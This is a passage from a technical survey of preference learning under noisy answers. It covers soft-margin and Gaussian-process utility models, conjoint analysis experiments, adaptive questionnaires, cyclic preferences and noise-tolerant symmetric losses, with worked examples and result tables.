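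On the four answers about flats, cross-validation picks the wrong value of C. At C = 0.1, the fits predict A1 correctly, tie on A2, and get A3 and A4 wrong. At C = 17, they predict A1 and A2 correctly, tie on A3, and get only A4 wrong. Cross-validation therefore selects C = 17, which gets N wrong. When A4 is held out, the fits at both values rightly disagree with it, but cross-validation counts this as an error. When any other answer is held out, A4 makes up a third of the remaining data.

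With more answers, random mistakes do less harm. Suppose a function has a true error rate e, and the held-out answers have a flip rate ε that is unrelated to the function's own errors. The measured error rate is then

e(1 − ε) + (1 − e)ε = ε + (1 − 2ε)e.

This apparent error rate rises with e as long as ε is below one half, so the better function still scores better on average, but the gap shrinks. If ε is 20%, functions with true error rates of 5% and 10% appear to have error rates of 23% and 26%. When one person answers 16 questions, each answer changes the measured error rate by more than six percentage points, which is too coarse to reveal a three-point gap. In his simulations, Zacharia therefore chose one penalty for all 100 people in a group, using their average cross-validation error.

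Mistakes that follow a pattern are a worse problem. If someone stops considering quietness halfway through a survey, the held-out answers will show the same neglect as the others, and cross-validation will favor the slack penalty that reproduces it. The method also assumes that future questions will resemble those in the survey. Zacharia points out that this assumption fails for orthogonal designs, in which researchers choose a balanced set of questions instead of a random sample.

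### Tests on consumer choices

Market researchers call the study of such trade-offs conjoint analysis. They ask people to choose between products described by attributes such as price and size, then estimate how much each person values each attribute. Evgeniou, Boussios and Zacharia (2005), in *Generalized Robust Conjoint Estimation*, compared the soft margin with three established methods on simulated consumers. Zacharia's thesis gives the experimental design and numerical results.

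Each simulated person answered 16 questions, each offering four products described by four attributes with four levels each. Zacharia drew the true utilities from a normal distribution and generated the answers with the version of the Bradley–Terry model for more than two options. He varied the amount of noise, the differences between people and the method of choosing questions. For each of the eight combinations of these settings, he simulated 100 people five times and tested the fitted functions on 100 new questions per person.

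Logistic regression, one of the competing methods, fits the Bradley–Terry model to each person separately. Hierarchical Bayes assumes that everyone's weights come from a common distribution, and estimates that distribution together with the individual weights. The polyhedral method takes a central point of the region of weights consistent with the answers. The table shows how often each method picked the product with the highest true utility; guessing would be right 25% of the time.

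| Noise | People | Questions | Polyhedral | Soft margin | Logistic regression | Hierarchical Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Varied | Random | 79.1% | 81.8% | 81.1% | 84.5% |
| High | Varied | Orthogonal | 81.2% | 82.7% | 82.7% | 85.5% |
| High | Similar | Random | 74.5% | 77.4% | 75.7% | 82.6% |
| High | Similar | Orthogonal | 76.9% | 78.6% | 78.3% | 83.8% |
| Low | Varied | Random | 84.0% | 85.9% | 86.9% | 88.2% |
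| Low | Varied | Orthogonal | 80.4% | 84.1% | 84.9% | 87.3% |
| Low | Similar | Random | 83.3% | 86.0% | 85.8% | 90.3% |
| Low | Similar | Orthogonal | 79.2% | 81.3% | 82.8% | 90.6% |

The soft margin beats the polyhedral method in every condition. It beats logistic regression by at most 1.7 points, mainly when answers are noisy and questions are random, and does slightly worse in three of the four low-noise conditions. The data followed the probability model that logistic regression and hierarchical Bayes assume, which favoured those methods. However, standard logistic regression has no penalty for large weights, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the soft margin gained from the hinge loss or just from having a penalty.

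According to the abstract of *Generalized Robust Conjoint Estimation*, the method is never worse than the best of its three rivals. In Zacharia's figures, however, hierarchical Bayes is ahead in all eight conditions, by as much as nine points. Hierarchical Bayes can use everyone's answers to estimate each person's weights, which helps most when people are similar. Zacharia tried to match this by averaging each person's soft-margin weights with the group mean, and came within 0.8 to 1.6 points in all but one condition. But he chose the proportions of that average by comparing the result with each person's true utility, so these results are an upper limit on how well the averaging can perform.

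Chapelle and Harchaoui (2004), in *A Machine Learning Approach to Conjoint Analysis*, tested a related method on real people as well. They squared the slacks and fitted each person's weights to everyone's answers, penalizing slack less on other people's answers than on the person's own. In simulations with four questions per person, their estimates were closer to the true weights than those of standard hierarchical Bayes in all four conditions.

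The order reversed on 11 commercial surveys. Their method mispredicted more choices than standard hierarchical Bayes in eight surveys and fewer in two, with one tie. In the worst case, it got 45% of choices wrong, compared with 25% for hierarchical Bayes. They suggest this may be partly because they chose a single pair of penalty weights for the whole population. Their method took 4.7 seconds on average, compared with 19 minutes for standard hierarchical Bayes, but a quick approximation to hierarchical Bayes took 1.8 seconds.

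Later work built the pooling into the optimisation itself. In *A Convex Optimization Approach to Modeling Consumer Heterogeneity in Conjoint Estimation*, Evgeniou, Pontil and Toubia (2006) pull each person's weights towards the population mean, as hierarchical Bayes does. In *Simultaneous preference estimation and heterogeneity control for choice-based conjoint*, Maldonado, López and Montoya (2017) estimate everyone's utility functions in a single problem that trades off fit against the size of the weights and the differences between people.

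### When the next question depends on a wrong answer

A wrong answer can do more damage when a program uses it to choose the next question. Toubia, Hauser and Simester published such a method, polyhedral questioning, in 2004. The weights that satisfy all the answers form a polyhedron, and the method uses a central point, the analytic centre, as its current estimate. It then looks for two options that score equally at that point and whose comparison cuts the polyhedron across its longest axis, so that the polyhedron shrinks quickly whichever option the person chooses.

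A wrong answer removes the part of the region that contains the true weights. Later answers only shrink what is left, so the estimate can never reach the true weights. After the four answers about flats, the ratio of quiet to space must lie between 2 and 3, although the true ratio is 1. If the next question offers two flats that tie at a ratio of 2.5, a truthful answer shrinks the range to between 2 and 2.5. Another truthful answer might shrink it to between 2 and 2.25. The estimate approaches 2 but cannot go below it, while N requires a ratio below 1.5.

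The person's answers will never reveal the mistake either, because the method asks only questions where both possible answers are consistent with the earlier answers. If a researcher chose the questions another way, the region can become empty. The polyhedral method then lowers the margin required for every answer by the same amount, just enough for some weights to qualify, and takes the centre of the new region. Toubia and colleagues describe this as giving fit infinite weight, since other goals affect only the choice among the weights that fit best.

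In 2008 Abernethy, Evgeniou and colleagues, in *Eliciting Consumer Preferences Using Robust Adaptive Choice Questionnaires*, kept the idea of asking about close calls but based it on a penalised fit. After n answers, their method minimises

Σ (1 − w·dᵢ)² + λ|w|², with λ = 1/n.

Here λ sets how heavily large weights are penalized, so a high λ has the same effect as a low C. The method for choosing questions needs second derivatives, which rules out the hinge loss because it has a corner at a margin of 1. The squared penalty has a closed-form solution, w = (ZᵀZ + λI)⁻¹Zᵀ1, where the rows of Z are the difference vectors, I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of ones. The program can therefore compute the next question while the person waits. It considers difference vectors of length 1 for which the two options tie under the current weights, and picks the one along which the total penalty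 is flattest, because the answers so far constrain the weights least in that direction.

On the four answers about flats, this method also starts badly, with a ratio of 2.11. With two features, only one direction produces a tie, so the next question is fixed. If the person answers it truthfully, the ratio falls to 1.88, which already contradicts A4. Two more truthful answers lower it to 1.67 and then 1.47, and the method gets N right. The mistaken answer stays in the data, but later answers can outweigh it.

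Abernethy and colleagues saw the same difference with 500 simulated people who answered 16 questions each. The error in their method's estimates kept falling, while the polyhedral estimates stopped improving after a few questions. When the simulated people made no mistakes, the polyhedral method also approached the true weights.

In a larger set of simulations, the new questions led to significantly better estimates than the polyhedral ones in all six comparisons with high noise. With hierarchical Bayes estimation for both, the new questions reduced the error by an average of 11.9% at high noise and 2.9% at low noise. The case for adapting questions at all was weaker at high noise, where the new questionnaires beat both fixed designs in only three of six comparisons.

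The researchers also asked 500 members of an online panel to choose between digital cameras, 125 for each of four ways of choosing questions. They compared how well the fitted weights predicted further choices and a ranking of six cameras. The new questions did best on eight of 12 measures and were never significantly worse than the others.

### The choice of units

The penalty |w|² can make predictions depend on the units used, a difficulty that linear programmes without it don't have. Suppose someone scores quiet in half-units, so that all the quiet numbers double. The flats and the answers stay the same, and the true weights become (1, 0.5). At C = 0.1, the fitted weights are now 0.1 × (2, 2) = (0.2, 0.2). The difference vector of N becomes (3, −4), so its margin is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, and the prediction, which was right before the change of units, is now wrong. This happens because a given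 preference for quiet now needs only half the weight, so the penalty term penalises it less.

Montazery and Wilson (2020), in *Scaling-invariant maximum margin preference learning*, raise this objection and add another about the size of each comparison. They argue that preferring a to b often conveys much the same information as preferring 2a to 2b. In one example, three answers have difference vectors (2, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 1), and the hard-margin weights are (0.5, 0.5). Multiplying the vectors by 0.6, 0.2 and 1 respectively changes the weights to (1, 2) and reverses the prediction for a pair with difference vector (2, −1.5). This second objection is open to dispute because, under the Bradley–Terry model, doubling the differences between two options makes a mistake less likely, so the two answers aren't equally strong evidence.

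Analysts commonly put all the features on a similar scale first, for example by making each run from 0 to 1. This is a convention, and Montazery and Wilson note that it can depend on which options happen to be in the data. Joachims set his scales by hand, dividing the length of a web address by 30 and the rank score by 100. The Bayesian reading of the penalty offers a better defence of scaling, because it treats all the weights as equally likely to be large. An analyst who expects quiet to matter less per unit can choose the units accordingly, though this requires knowledge beyond the answers.

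Montazery and Wilson's own solution is to draw a conclusion only if it holds under every scaling. This avoids having to choose units, but the program often makes no recommendation. In tests on 13 sets of answers from a ride-sharing database, conclusions that held for every scaling of the features settled 59% of new pairs on average. Requiring them to hold for every scaling of the answers as well reduced this to 16%. The strictest test, which accepts a conclusion only if it holds for every weight vector that fits the answers, settled 8%.

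These tests work only on consistent answers, so Montazery and Wilson suggest ways to repair an inconsistent set. One is to repeatedly delete the answer whose difference vector points most strongly against the others, until some weights fit the rest. On the five answers about flats, this rule deletes the mistaken A4, then the correct A2, and keeps the mistaken A5. Another is to give each answer its own extra feature with a small value ε. The weight on that feature can make up any shortfall in the margin, so every set of answers becomes consistent. Since the method minimises the sum of the squared weights, each shortfall adds its square divided by ε² to the objective. This is equivalent to a soft margin with squared slacks, and the researcher still has to set the penalty by choosing ε.

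## Smooth utility functions and random choice models, from 2005

A utility function flexible enough to describe Alice's preference for a moderate room temperature can also fit her mistakes. The usual safeguard is to require a smooth function, which gives similar options similar utilities. Suppose someone prefers 21 degrees to 17, and 23 to 19. A smooth function that fits both answers will probably also rate 22 above 18, so those two answers can outweigh a third, contradictory answer.

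### Three ways to require smoothness

One way to favour smooth utility functions is to penalise abrupt changes, using a kernel. A kernel k(x, x′) measures how similar two options are. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−|x − x′|²/2ℓ²), is 1 for identical options and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the length-scale ℓ. For temperatures one degree apart, the similarity is 0.95 if ℓ is 3 degrees and 0.14 if ℓ is half a degree. The program writes the utility function as a sum of kernels with coefficients aᵢ, u(x) = Σ aᵢk(x, xᵢ), and adds the kernel norm, Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢaⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ), to the penalty for misfit. This norm is large for functions that rise and fall over distances much shorter than ℓ. If the kernel is x·x′, the utility function is linear and the norm equals the sum of its squared weights, which is the penalty in the soft margin.

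Another way is to assume a Gaussian-process prior. Before any answers arrive, the program treats the utilities of any set of options as jointly normal, with covariances given by the kernel, so neighbouring options probably have similar utilities. The answers update this distribution, which also measures how uncertain the utilities still are.

The third way is to limit the slope: |u(x) − u(y)| ≤ L|x − y| for all x and y. This rules out functions steeper than L but leaves the rest equally acceptable.

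### Preference learning with Gaussian processes

*Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Chu and Ghahramani, 2005) fitted pairwise comparisons with a model that many later methods build on. The model's prior has mean zero and the Gaussian kernel as its covariance, so each option's utility has a prior variance of 1.

For the answers, they assume that a person who compares v with u adds an independent normal error, with variance σ², to each utility and picks the larger sum. This gives

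P(v over u) = Φ(z), where z = (f(v) − f(u)) / (√2 σ),

f is the utility function and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It is the Thurstone–Mosteller model, with the shape of the utility function left open. The noise parameter σ sets how readily the model will attribute an answer to error.

Multiplying the prior by the probability of all the answers gives the posterior distribution of the utilities, which has no simple form. Chu and Ghahramani first find its peak, by minimising

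S(f) = −Σ ln Φ(zₖ) + ½ fᵀK⁻¹f,

where f is now the list of utilities of the options in the data, and K is the matrix of their kernel values. The sum runs over the answers. S is convex, so the search can't get stuck at a false minimum. They then replace the posterior with a normal distribution that has the same peak and the same curvature there, which is called the Laplace approximation.

They choose the length-scale and σ by maximising the evidence, which is the probability that the model gives to the recorded answers, averaged over the prior. A very flexible model can fit almost any set of answers, so it gives little probability to each. The Laplace approximation gives an explicit formula for the evidence, which the program can maximise by gradient ascent. This method needs no held-out answers, unlike the cross-validation used to set C.

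To predict a new choice between r and s, the model takes the difference between their expected utilities. It divides this by a standard deviation that combines the response noise with the remaining uncertainty about the utilities, then applies Φ to the result. For two options unlike any in the data, both expected utilities are close to zero, so the prediction is close to 50%.

Chu and Ghahramani compared their Gaussian process method with a support vector machine using the same kernel on five data sets. The Gaussian process mispredicted between 12.1% and 17.8% of new pairs, and the support vector machine between 13.3% and 20.4%. The difference was significant on three of the data sets. Because every comparison was generated from exact numerical values, the data contained no wrong answers. The results therefore show that the method can learn curved functions, but not how well it handles wrong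 answers.

They also tried giving each feature its own length-scale. On Boston house prices, with 700 comparisons and 13 features, this reduced the error from 12.9% to 10.4%. On a chemical data set with only 100 comparisons and 27 features, the error rose from 14.4% to 16.6%.

### One mistaken answer at two length-scales

Consider an invented person who always prefers the warmer of two rooms between 17 and 23 degrees. They correctly choose 21 over 17 and 23 over 19, but choose 18 over 22 by mistake. With σ = 1, minimising S gives these utilities:

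| Temperature | 17 | 18 | 19 | 21 | 22 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ = 0.5 degrees | −0.32 | 0.29 | −0.32 | 0.32 | −0.29 | 0.32 |
| ℓ = 3 degrees | −0.17 | −0.13 | −0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.17 |

At the short length-scale, a temperature tells the model little about its neighbours. The function fits all three answers by dipping at 22 and jumping at 18, and it gives the person only a 34% chance of preferring 22 to 18. At the long length-scale, the utilities rise steadily, and the chance is 57%. (Both figures use the fitted utilities alone. Allowing for uncertainty about them would bring the figures closer to 50%.)

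Here the evidence favours the short length-scale, which is the wrong one. For three answers about six different options, an exact formula gives evidence of 0.114 for the short length-scale and 0.089 for the long one. Under the long length-scale the three questions are closely related, so split answers are less likely. If the person had made no mistake, the evidence would have been 0.136 for the short and 0.195 for the long. Two correct answers to neighbouring questions aren't enough to establish that the third is a slip, because some people may really dislike 22 degrees. More answers about similar pairs can show whether it is.

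The length-scale alone doesn't protect against mistakes. If σ is small enough, a Gaussian kernel with any length-scale can fit any set of answers that contains no reversals or cycles. The curve with the long length-scale would then bend as well.

### How a penalty corresponds to a prior

The second term of S, ½fᵀK⁻¹f, is half the kernel norm. A fit with a smoothness penalty therefore gives the most probable utilities under the Gaussian-process prior, if the loss for each answer is −ln Φ(z).

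The correspondence also gives the strength of the penalty a meaning. Suppose the prior variance of each utility is s² instead of 1, and measure utilities in units of the noise by writing f = σg. Then

S = −Σ ln Φ((g(vₖ) − g(uₖ))/√2) + ½ (σ²/s²) gᵀK⁻¹g.

The penalty's strength is σ²/s², the ratio of noise variance to prior variance. The penalty should be strong for someone who answers carelessly or whose utilities probably differ little. Doubling both the noise and prior standard deviations leaves the predictions unchanged. In the soft margin, C corresponds roughly to s²/σ².

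The hinge loss does not correspond exactly to a probability model of this kind. For a loss to be the negative logarithm of a probability, the values of e^(−loss) for the two possible answers must add up to the same total at every margin. For the hinge loss, they add up to 0.74 at a margin of 0 and 1.14 at a margin of 1.

The correspondence is also exact for squared losses. If the margins have normal errors around 1 with variance σ², and each weight has prior variance τ², then the penalty on large weights is λ = σ²/τ². The adaptive questionnaires of Abernethy and colleagues, which use squared losses, set λ = 1/n after n answers. This implies that the noise variance is a quarter of the prior variance after four answers and a sixteenth after 16, although the person hasn't become any more careful. The setting may still predict well, but it's hard to defend as a description of the person.

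### IncVNM, a current method with a slope bound

*IncVNM* (Wei and Liu, 2026) combines a slope bound with the violation variables of the 1970s. It recommends products with uncertain outcomes, such as shares, by learning a utility function u for the outcomes. The value V(A) of a product A is its expected utility, the average of u over its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A program can then value a new product without data on anyone choosing it.

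The data are clicks. Wei and Liu assume that people click first on the product they like most, so each click is a preference over later clicks, and the last product clicked is preferred to everything left unclicked. After each page of products, the program updates the utility function:

minimise D(u, u₀) + γ Σ ω_q ξ_q

subject to

- V(A_q) − V(B_q) + ξ_q ≥ 0 and ξ_q ≥ 0 for every comparison q of A_q over B_q,
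- u never falls as the outcome improves, and its slope never exceeds L,
- u keeps the values of u₀ at the two ends of the range.

Here u₀ is the previous estimate, and D is the area between the graphs of the two functions. The fixed end values do the work of LINMAP's scaling rule and, as in LINMAP, an answer needs slack only if the model disagrees with it. The price of slack is γ times the confidence weight

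ω = 2 / (1 + e^(−m|Δ|)) − 1,

where Δ is the margin of the comparison under u₀. With m = 100, as in the experiments, a margin of 0 gives a weight of 0, a margin of 0.01 gives 0.46 and a margin of 0.05 gives 0.99.

This makes sense if people err mostly on close calls, because the formula gives those answers little weight. But it ignores the sign of Δ, so a click that contradicts the previous estimate by 0.05 gets almost full weight, even though such a click is probably a slip once the estimate is good. D limits the effect of these clicks by penalizing any large change to the utility function.

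The slope bound can't have had much effect in the experiments. Wei and Liu set L to 100 and rounded monthly returns to the nearest percentage point, so the function could rise by 1 between neighbouring outcomes, as much as the initial estimate rises between a 20% loss and a 20% gain. They didn't try other values of L.

They tested the method on a simulated investor who chose among 463 American shares, shown eight to a page over 580 pages. They altered each page's sequence of clicks with a set probability, by swapping two clicks, adding one or removing one. A single alteration leaves many of the page's comparisons correct, so this probability isn't a flip rate. The table gives the average distance, in places, between a share's position in a list of eight and its position in the investor's true ranking of all the shares. One competitor, distribution-aware BPR, fits a Bradley–Terry model to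 histograms of returns. The other, mean–variance, ignores clicks and ranks shares by average return minus variance.

| Error probability per page | IncVNM's top eight | Distribution-aware BPR's top eight | Mean–variance top eight | Eight shares IncVNM displayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 15.0 | 14.7 | 6.2 |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 17.1 | 14.7 | 14.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 18.7 | 14.7 | 15.6 |

The learned utility function stayed fairly accurate as errors increased. The lists the investor saw were less accurate, because the program draws them partly at random to learn more. At an error probability of 0.5, these lists were slightly worse than the mean–variance list, although Wei and Liu describe their method as the best at every error rate. They leave tests with real users to future work.

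### When a cycle is more than noise

All of these methods assume that people answer according to a single utility function, so they treat any cycle as error. Chau, González and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes*, argue that many cycles reflect real preferences. Someone may compare A with B on one criterion and C with A on another, because C has a feature that brings the second criterion to mind. A model that fits a single utility function to such a cycle will mispredict at least one of the choices, however much data it has.

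They replace the difference f(x) − f(x′) with a general function g(x, x′), which gives the strength of preference for x over x′. The only requirement is that g(x′, x) = −g(x, x′). They give g a Gaussian-process prior, so similar pairs of options still get similar predictions, and correct answers about similar pairs can still outweigh a mistaken one.

The two models differ in how far an answer carries. If a single utility function exists, the covariance between the preference for u over u′ and the preference for v over v′ is

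k(u, v) + k(u′, v′) − k(u, v′) − k(u′, v).

The general model uses products instead:

k(u, v)k(u′, v′) − k(u, v′)k(u′, v).

Suppose three options, A, B and C, are so different that the kernel value between any two is 0. Under a single utility function, the preferences for A over B and for A over C have a correlation of one half, since both depend on the utility of A. In the general model the correlation is 0, so knowing the first preference doesn't help predict the second. The general model can represent a cycle because it doesn't link preferences in this way. Benavoli notes that models without a utility function need a lot of data to learn regularities such as transitivity, which are built into a utility function.

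Chau and colleagues fitted both models to 70% of the comparisons in four collections and predicted the rest. They also trained a logistic regression on the features of both competitors, entering each comparison once in each order. Because the model is linear, this symmetry forces the two competitors' weights to be exact opposites, which makes it a Bradley–Terry model with a linear utility function. It therefore still assumes a single ranking, although they present it as a way of avoiding that assumption.

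| Data | General model | Single ranking, Gaussian process | Single ranking, linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contests between chameleons | 78% | 51% | 71% |
| Contests between flat lizards | 83% | 80% | 77% |
| American football, 19 seasons | 59% | 51% | 65% |
| Citations between computer science papers | 74% | 66% | 62% |

The general model beats the single-ranking Gaussian process on all four collections, though not significantly for the lizards. Chau and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistent preferences are common, but none of the collections records one person's preferences, and the linear model's results weaken the conclusion further. In football, a single linear ranking predicts best. For the chameleons, it reaches 71% while the single-ranking Gaussian process does no better than guessing, so much of the gap between the two Gaussian processes may reflect a poor fit. Citations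 almost always point to earlier papers, so a ranking by date would agree with nearly all of them, and the general model's advantage there probably comes from learning which topics cite which.

### Separating the rankable part from the cyclic part

A set of comparisons can also be partly rankable. Singh and Davidov (2024), in *The analysis of paired comparison data in the presence of cyclicality*, study comparisons that record a strength, such as the points difference in a match. Let νᵢⱼ be the expected strength of i over j. Items can be given scores whose differences equal these strengths if and only if νᵢⱼ + νⱼₖ + νₖᵢ = 0 for every three items. Any set of strengths is the sum of a part that meets this condition and a cyclic part orthogonal to it.

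Suppose that ν₁₂ = 2, ν₂₃ = 2 and ν₁₃ = 1. Going round the triangle gives 2 + 2 − 1 = 3 instead of 0. Dividing the 3 equally among the three sides gives a cyclic part in which item 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1, each by 1. Subtracting it leaves ν₁₂ = 1, ν₂₃ = 1 and ν₁₃ = 2, which the scores 1, 0 and −1 fit exactly. The original strengths rank the items consistently as 1, 2, 3, and the cyclic part affects only their sizes. If the cyclic part were more than twice as large, item 3 would beat item 1 and the preferences would form a cycle.

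In 2011, Xiaoye Jiang and colleagues refined this split using discrete Hodge theory, a branch of mathematics that describes flows on networks. They divided the cyclic part into circulation around triangles and circulation around longer loops. Circulation around longer loops arises only if some pairs were never compared.

Real data always contain some apparent circulation, because the measured strengths are noisy. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) tests whether there is more than noise would produce. Singh and Davidov fit the best single scale, square the gap between each pair's average result and the fitted difference, weight it by the pair's number of comparisons, and sum over all pairs. They compare the total with what a single scale plus random error would give.

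Kendall and Smith's older test, from 1940, counts cyclic triples. In a simulation with 30 items, ten comparisons per pair and two overlapping cycles, it detected the cycles 7.8% of the time, while the new test detected them 81.8% of the time. Counting triples ignores how strong each preference is, and it can't detect a cyclic part too weak to reverse any result. Neither test can detect cycles if the comparisons form no loops.

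The new test rejected a single scale in all nine basketball seasons that Singh and Davidov examined. A team whose strength changed during the season could also produce this result, since the test assumes fixed strengths. About half of the teams in cycles one season were in cycles the next, compared with 39% of the other teams. Singh and Davidov conclude that one season's cyclic teams don't reliably predict the next season's misfit.

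For data that record which option was chosen but not how strongly it was preferred, such as the answers about flats, they suggest comparing the share of times i beats j with the Bradley–Terry prediction. They consider this unsatisfactory because it doesn't properly account for yes-or-no data, and they leave a better test as an open problem.

### Which model predicts new choices better

Even if a cyclic part exists, ignoring it can improve predictions. Singh and Davidov show that if every pair of K items has m comparisons with error variance σ², estimating a pair from its own results alone gives a variance of σ²/m. A single scale draws on all the results and reduces the variance to 2σ²/(mK), which for 30 items is 15 times smaller. The price is an error equal to the pair's cyclic part, c. The single scale therefore predicts the pair's true strength better, on average, whenever

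c² < (σ²/m)(1 − 2/K).

With 30 items and one comparison per pair, the cyclic part must be almost as large as the noise (0.97σ) before it is worth giving up the single scale. The threshold falls to 0.31σ with ten comparisons per pair and to 0.10σ with a hundred. Smoothing over similar pairs, as Chau and colleagues do, lowers it further, because the estimate for each pair also uses data from similar pairs.

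Their simulations with 30 items fit this pattern. When one utility function generated all the results and few pairs were compared, the single-ranking model predicted held-out results best. When several utility functions generated the results, its accuracy fell sharply, while the general model's stayed fairly stable.

A questionnaire with 16 answers from one person is close to the first case, so a single smooth utility function is the safer choice unless the person's cycles are large. A company with thousands of answers about the same products can fit both models and compare them on held-out choices. But if the answers come from many people, the general model may predict better even if nobody has cyclic preferences. For example, if three people rank three products in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

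## Which loss functions tolerate wrong answers, from 2008

With only 16 answers from one person, any method can go wrong by chance. More answers reduce that risk, but they don't always correct for mistakes, because some loss functions lead to a wrong utility function no matter how many answers there are. Whether this happens depends on how the mistakes arise.

### Three models of noise

Under uniform flips, every answer has the same chance ε of being wrong, however hard the question is. Slips of the finger are roughly like this. Under closeness-dependent flips, the chance of a wrong answer approaches one half as the two options become equal in value and falls as the gap widens. The Bradley–Terry model works this way, and some real errors seem to as well, since people in the kidney study changed their minds more often on harder choices. In the adversarial model, an opponent can reverse any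 answers, up to a fixed share of the total.

Ge and colleagues describe uniform flips as the easiest noise to learn from and adversarial flips as the hardest. For example, suppose two utility functions disagree on 10% of pairs. An adversary who may reverse 5% of the answers can flip a random half of the disputed ones. Both functions then contradict 5% of the answers, and no choice of loss function reveals which is right.

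### Why logistic fitting survives close calls but not slips

Take a pair with a true margin of m, so that under the Bradley–Terry model people choose the better option with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−m)). If the fitted model gives the pair a margin of t, its average logistic loss is

p ln(1 + e^(−t)) + (1 − p) ln(1 + e^t).

The derivative with respect to t is 1/(1 + e^(−t)) − p, which is zero when t = m. The true utilities therefore minimise the average loss on every pair at once, whatever mix of questions the researcher asks. With enough answers, reversed choices between similarly valued options even help, because their frequency shows how close the options are.

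Extra uniform flips distort the fitted margins. If each answer is flipped with probability ε, the probability of choosing the better option changes from p to ε + (1 − 2ε)p. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) uses this formula in its analysis. If ε is 10%, people appear to choose the better option at most 90% of the time, so the best-fitting margin for a pair never exceeds ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20. True margins of 1, 3 and 7 become 0.78, 1.83 and 2.19. The signs are still right, but large margins shrink more than small ones.

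Extra flips can reverse a ranking. Suppose options A, B, C and D have true utilities of 7, 6, 3 and 0, and a person compares A with D, B with C, and C with D many times each. Logistic fitting sets D to 0, C to 1.83, B to 3.67 and A to 2.19, which ranks B above A. Without the extra flips, it would have recovered 7 for A and 6 for B. A more flexible utility function wouldn't help, because this one can already give each option any value. The researcher would need enough direct comparisons of A with B, or a correction based on a known flip rate.

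### The symmetry condition

Some losses need no correction. Manwani and Sastry (2011), in *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization*, showed that uniform flips don't change which function contradicts the fewest answers on average. Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2014), in *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise*, extended the result to every loss ℓ for which

ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) = K

at every margin m, where K is a constant.

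The proof is short. Let R(u) be the average loss of a utility function u on the answers before any flips. Flipping an answer changes its margin from m to −m, and its loss from ℓ(m) to K − ℓ(m). With a flip rate of ε, the average loss becomes

(1 − ε)R(u) + ε(K − R(u)) = (1 − 2ε)R(u) + εK.

εK is the same for every function, and 1 − 2ε is positive if ε is below one half. The flips then leave the order of the functions unchanged, including which comes first, and the researcher doesn't need to know ε. Van Rooyen and colleagues prove a converse, that only symmetric losses preserve the order of all functions, including randomised ones, on every data set.

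The table compares six losses. The last column shows how fast each loss would fall if the margin rose, for an answer that the model contradicts by 5.

| Loss | Formula | ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) at m = 0 | At m = 1 | At m = 3 | Pull at m = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − m) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Logistic | ln(1 + e^(−m)) | 1.39 | 1.63 | 3.10 | 0.99 |
| Squared | (1 − m)² | 2 | 4 | 20 | 12 |
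| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e^m) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.007 |
| Ramp | (1 − m)/2, limited to the range 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Unhinged | 1 − m | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The sigmoid, ramp and unhinged losses pass the test. The logistic loss fails, and the hinge loss passes only when all margins stay between −1 and 1.

The squared loss doesn't tolerate noise in general either, but Manwani and Sastry prove that it tolerates uniform flips when the function is linear. Abernethy and colleagues used the formula w = (ZᵀZ + λI)⁻¹Zᵀ1 for their questionnaires. A flipped answer reverses a difference vector, which leaves ZᵀZ unchanged. Flips with probability ε multiply Zᵀ1 by 1 − 2ε on average, so for a fixed set of questions the average weights all shrink by that factor.

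### Flip rates that vary between pairs

If answer i has its own flip rate εᵢ, a symmetric loss in effect multiplies that answer's clean loss by 1 − 2εᵢ. Questions with more errors therefore count for less, which can change which function is best. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the best function stays the same if its clean loss is zero. Otherwise, if the lowest possible clean loss is r and no flip rate exceeds ε_max, the function learned from the noisy answers has a clean loss of at most r/(1 − 2ε_max), which is 5r when ε_max is 40%. This bound is nearly useless for Bradley–Terry noise, because the flip rate approaches 50% when the two options are almost equally good.

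Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) apply symmetric losses to comparisons in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*. They argue that these losses also tolerate errors that are more common in one direction, because swapping the two options turns one kind of error into the other. The argument covers someone who tends to choose the option on the left, provided the researcher assigns positions at random.

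It's less convincing for their own example, an annotator who favours GPT-4's replies over an older model's regardless of quality. The errors fall only on pairs where the older model's reply is better. If the annotator gets 45% of those pairs wrong, a symmetric loss gives them a tenth of the weight of the other pairs. Swapping positions doesn't change that, and the learned function may pick up the annotator's bias.

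### How a tenth of the answers can defeat a convex loss

*Random Classification Noise Defeats All Convex Potential Boosters* (Long and Servedio, 2008) studies boosting, a family of methods that build a weighted vote out of simple rules by lowering a loss step by step. For any loss in a broad convex class and any uniform rate of label flips above zero, the paper constructs four examples that a linear function classifies perfectly. Minimising the loss on those examples with labels flipped at that rate gives a function that misclassifies two of the four.

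The journal version, Long and Servedio (2009), names the examples by their roles: one "large margin" example, one "puller" and two "penalizers". The same construction works for comparisons between flats. Suppose someone cares twice as much about space as about quiet, and 10% of their answers are flipped at random. The table gives the margins of the correct answers, first at the true weights and then at the weights that minimise the hinge and logistic losses with no penalty on large weights.

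| Question | Difference vector (space, quiet) | True weights (2, 1) | Hinge fit (0.025, 0.195) | Logistic fit (0.063, 0.184) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large margin | (40, 0) | 80 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Puller | (1, 5) | 7 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Penalizer, asked twice as often | (1, −1) | 1 | −0.17 | −0.12 |

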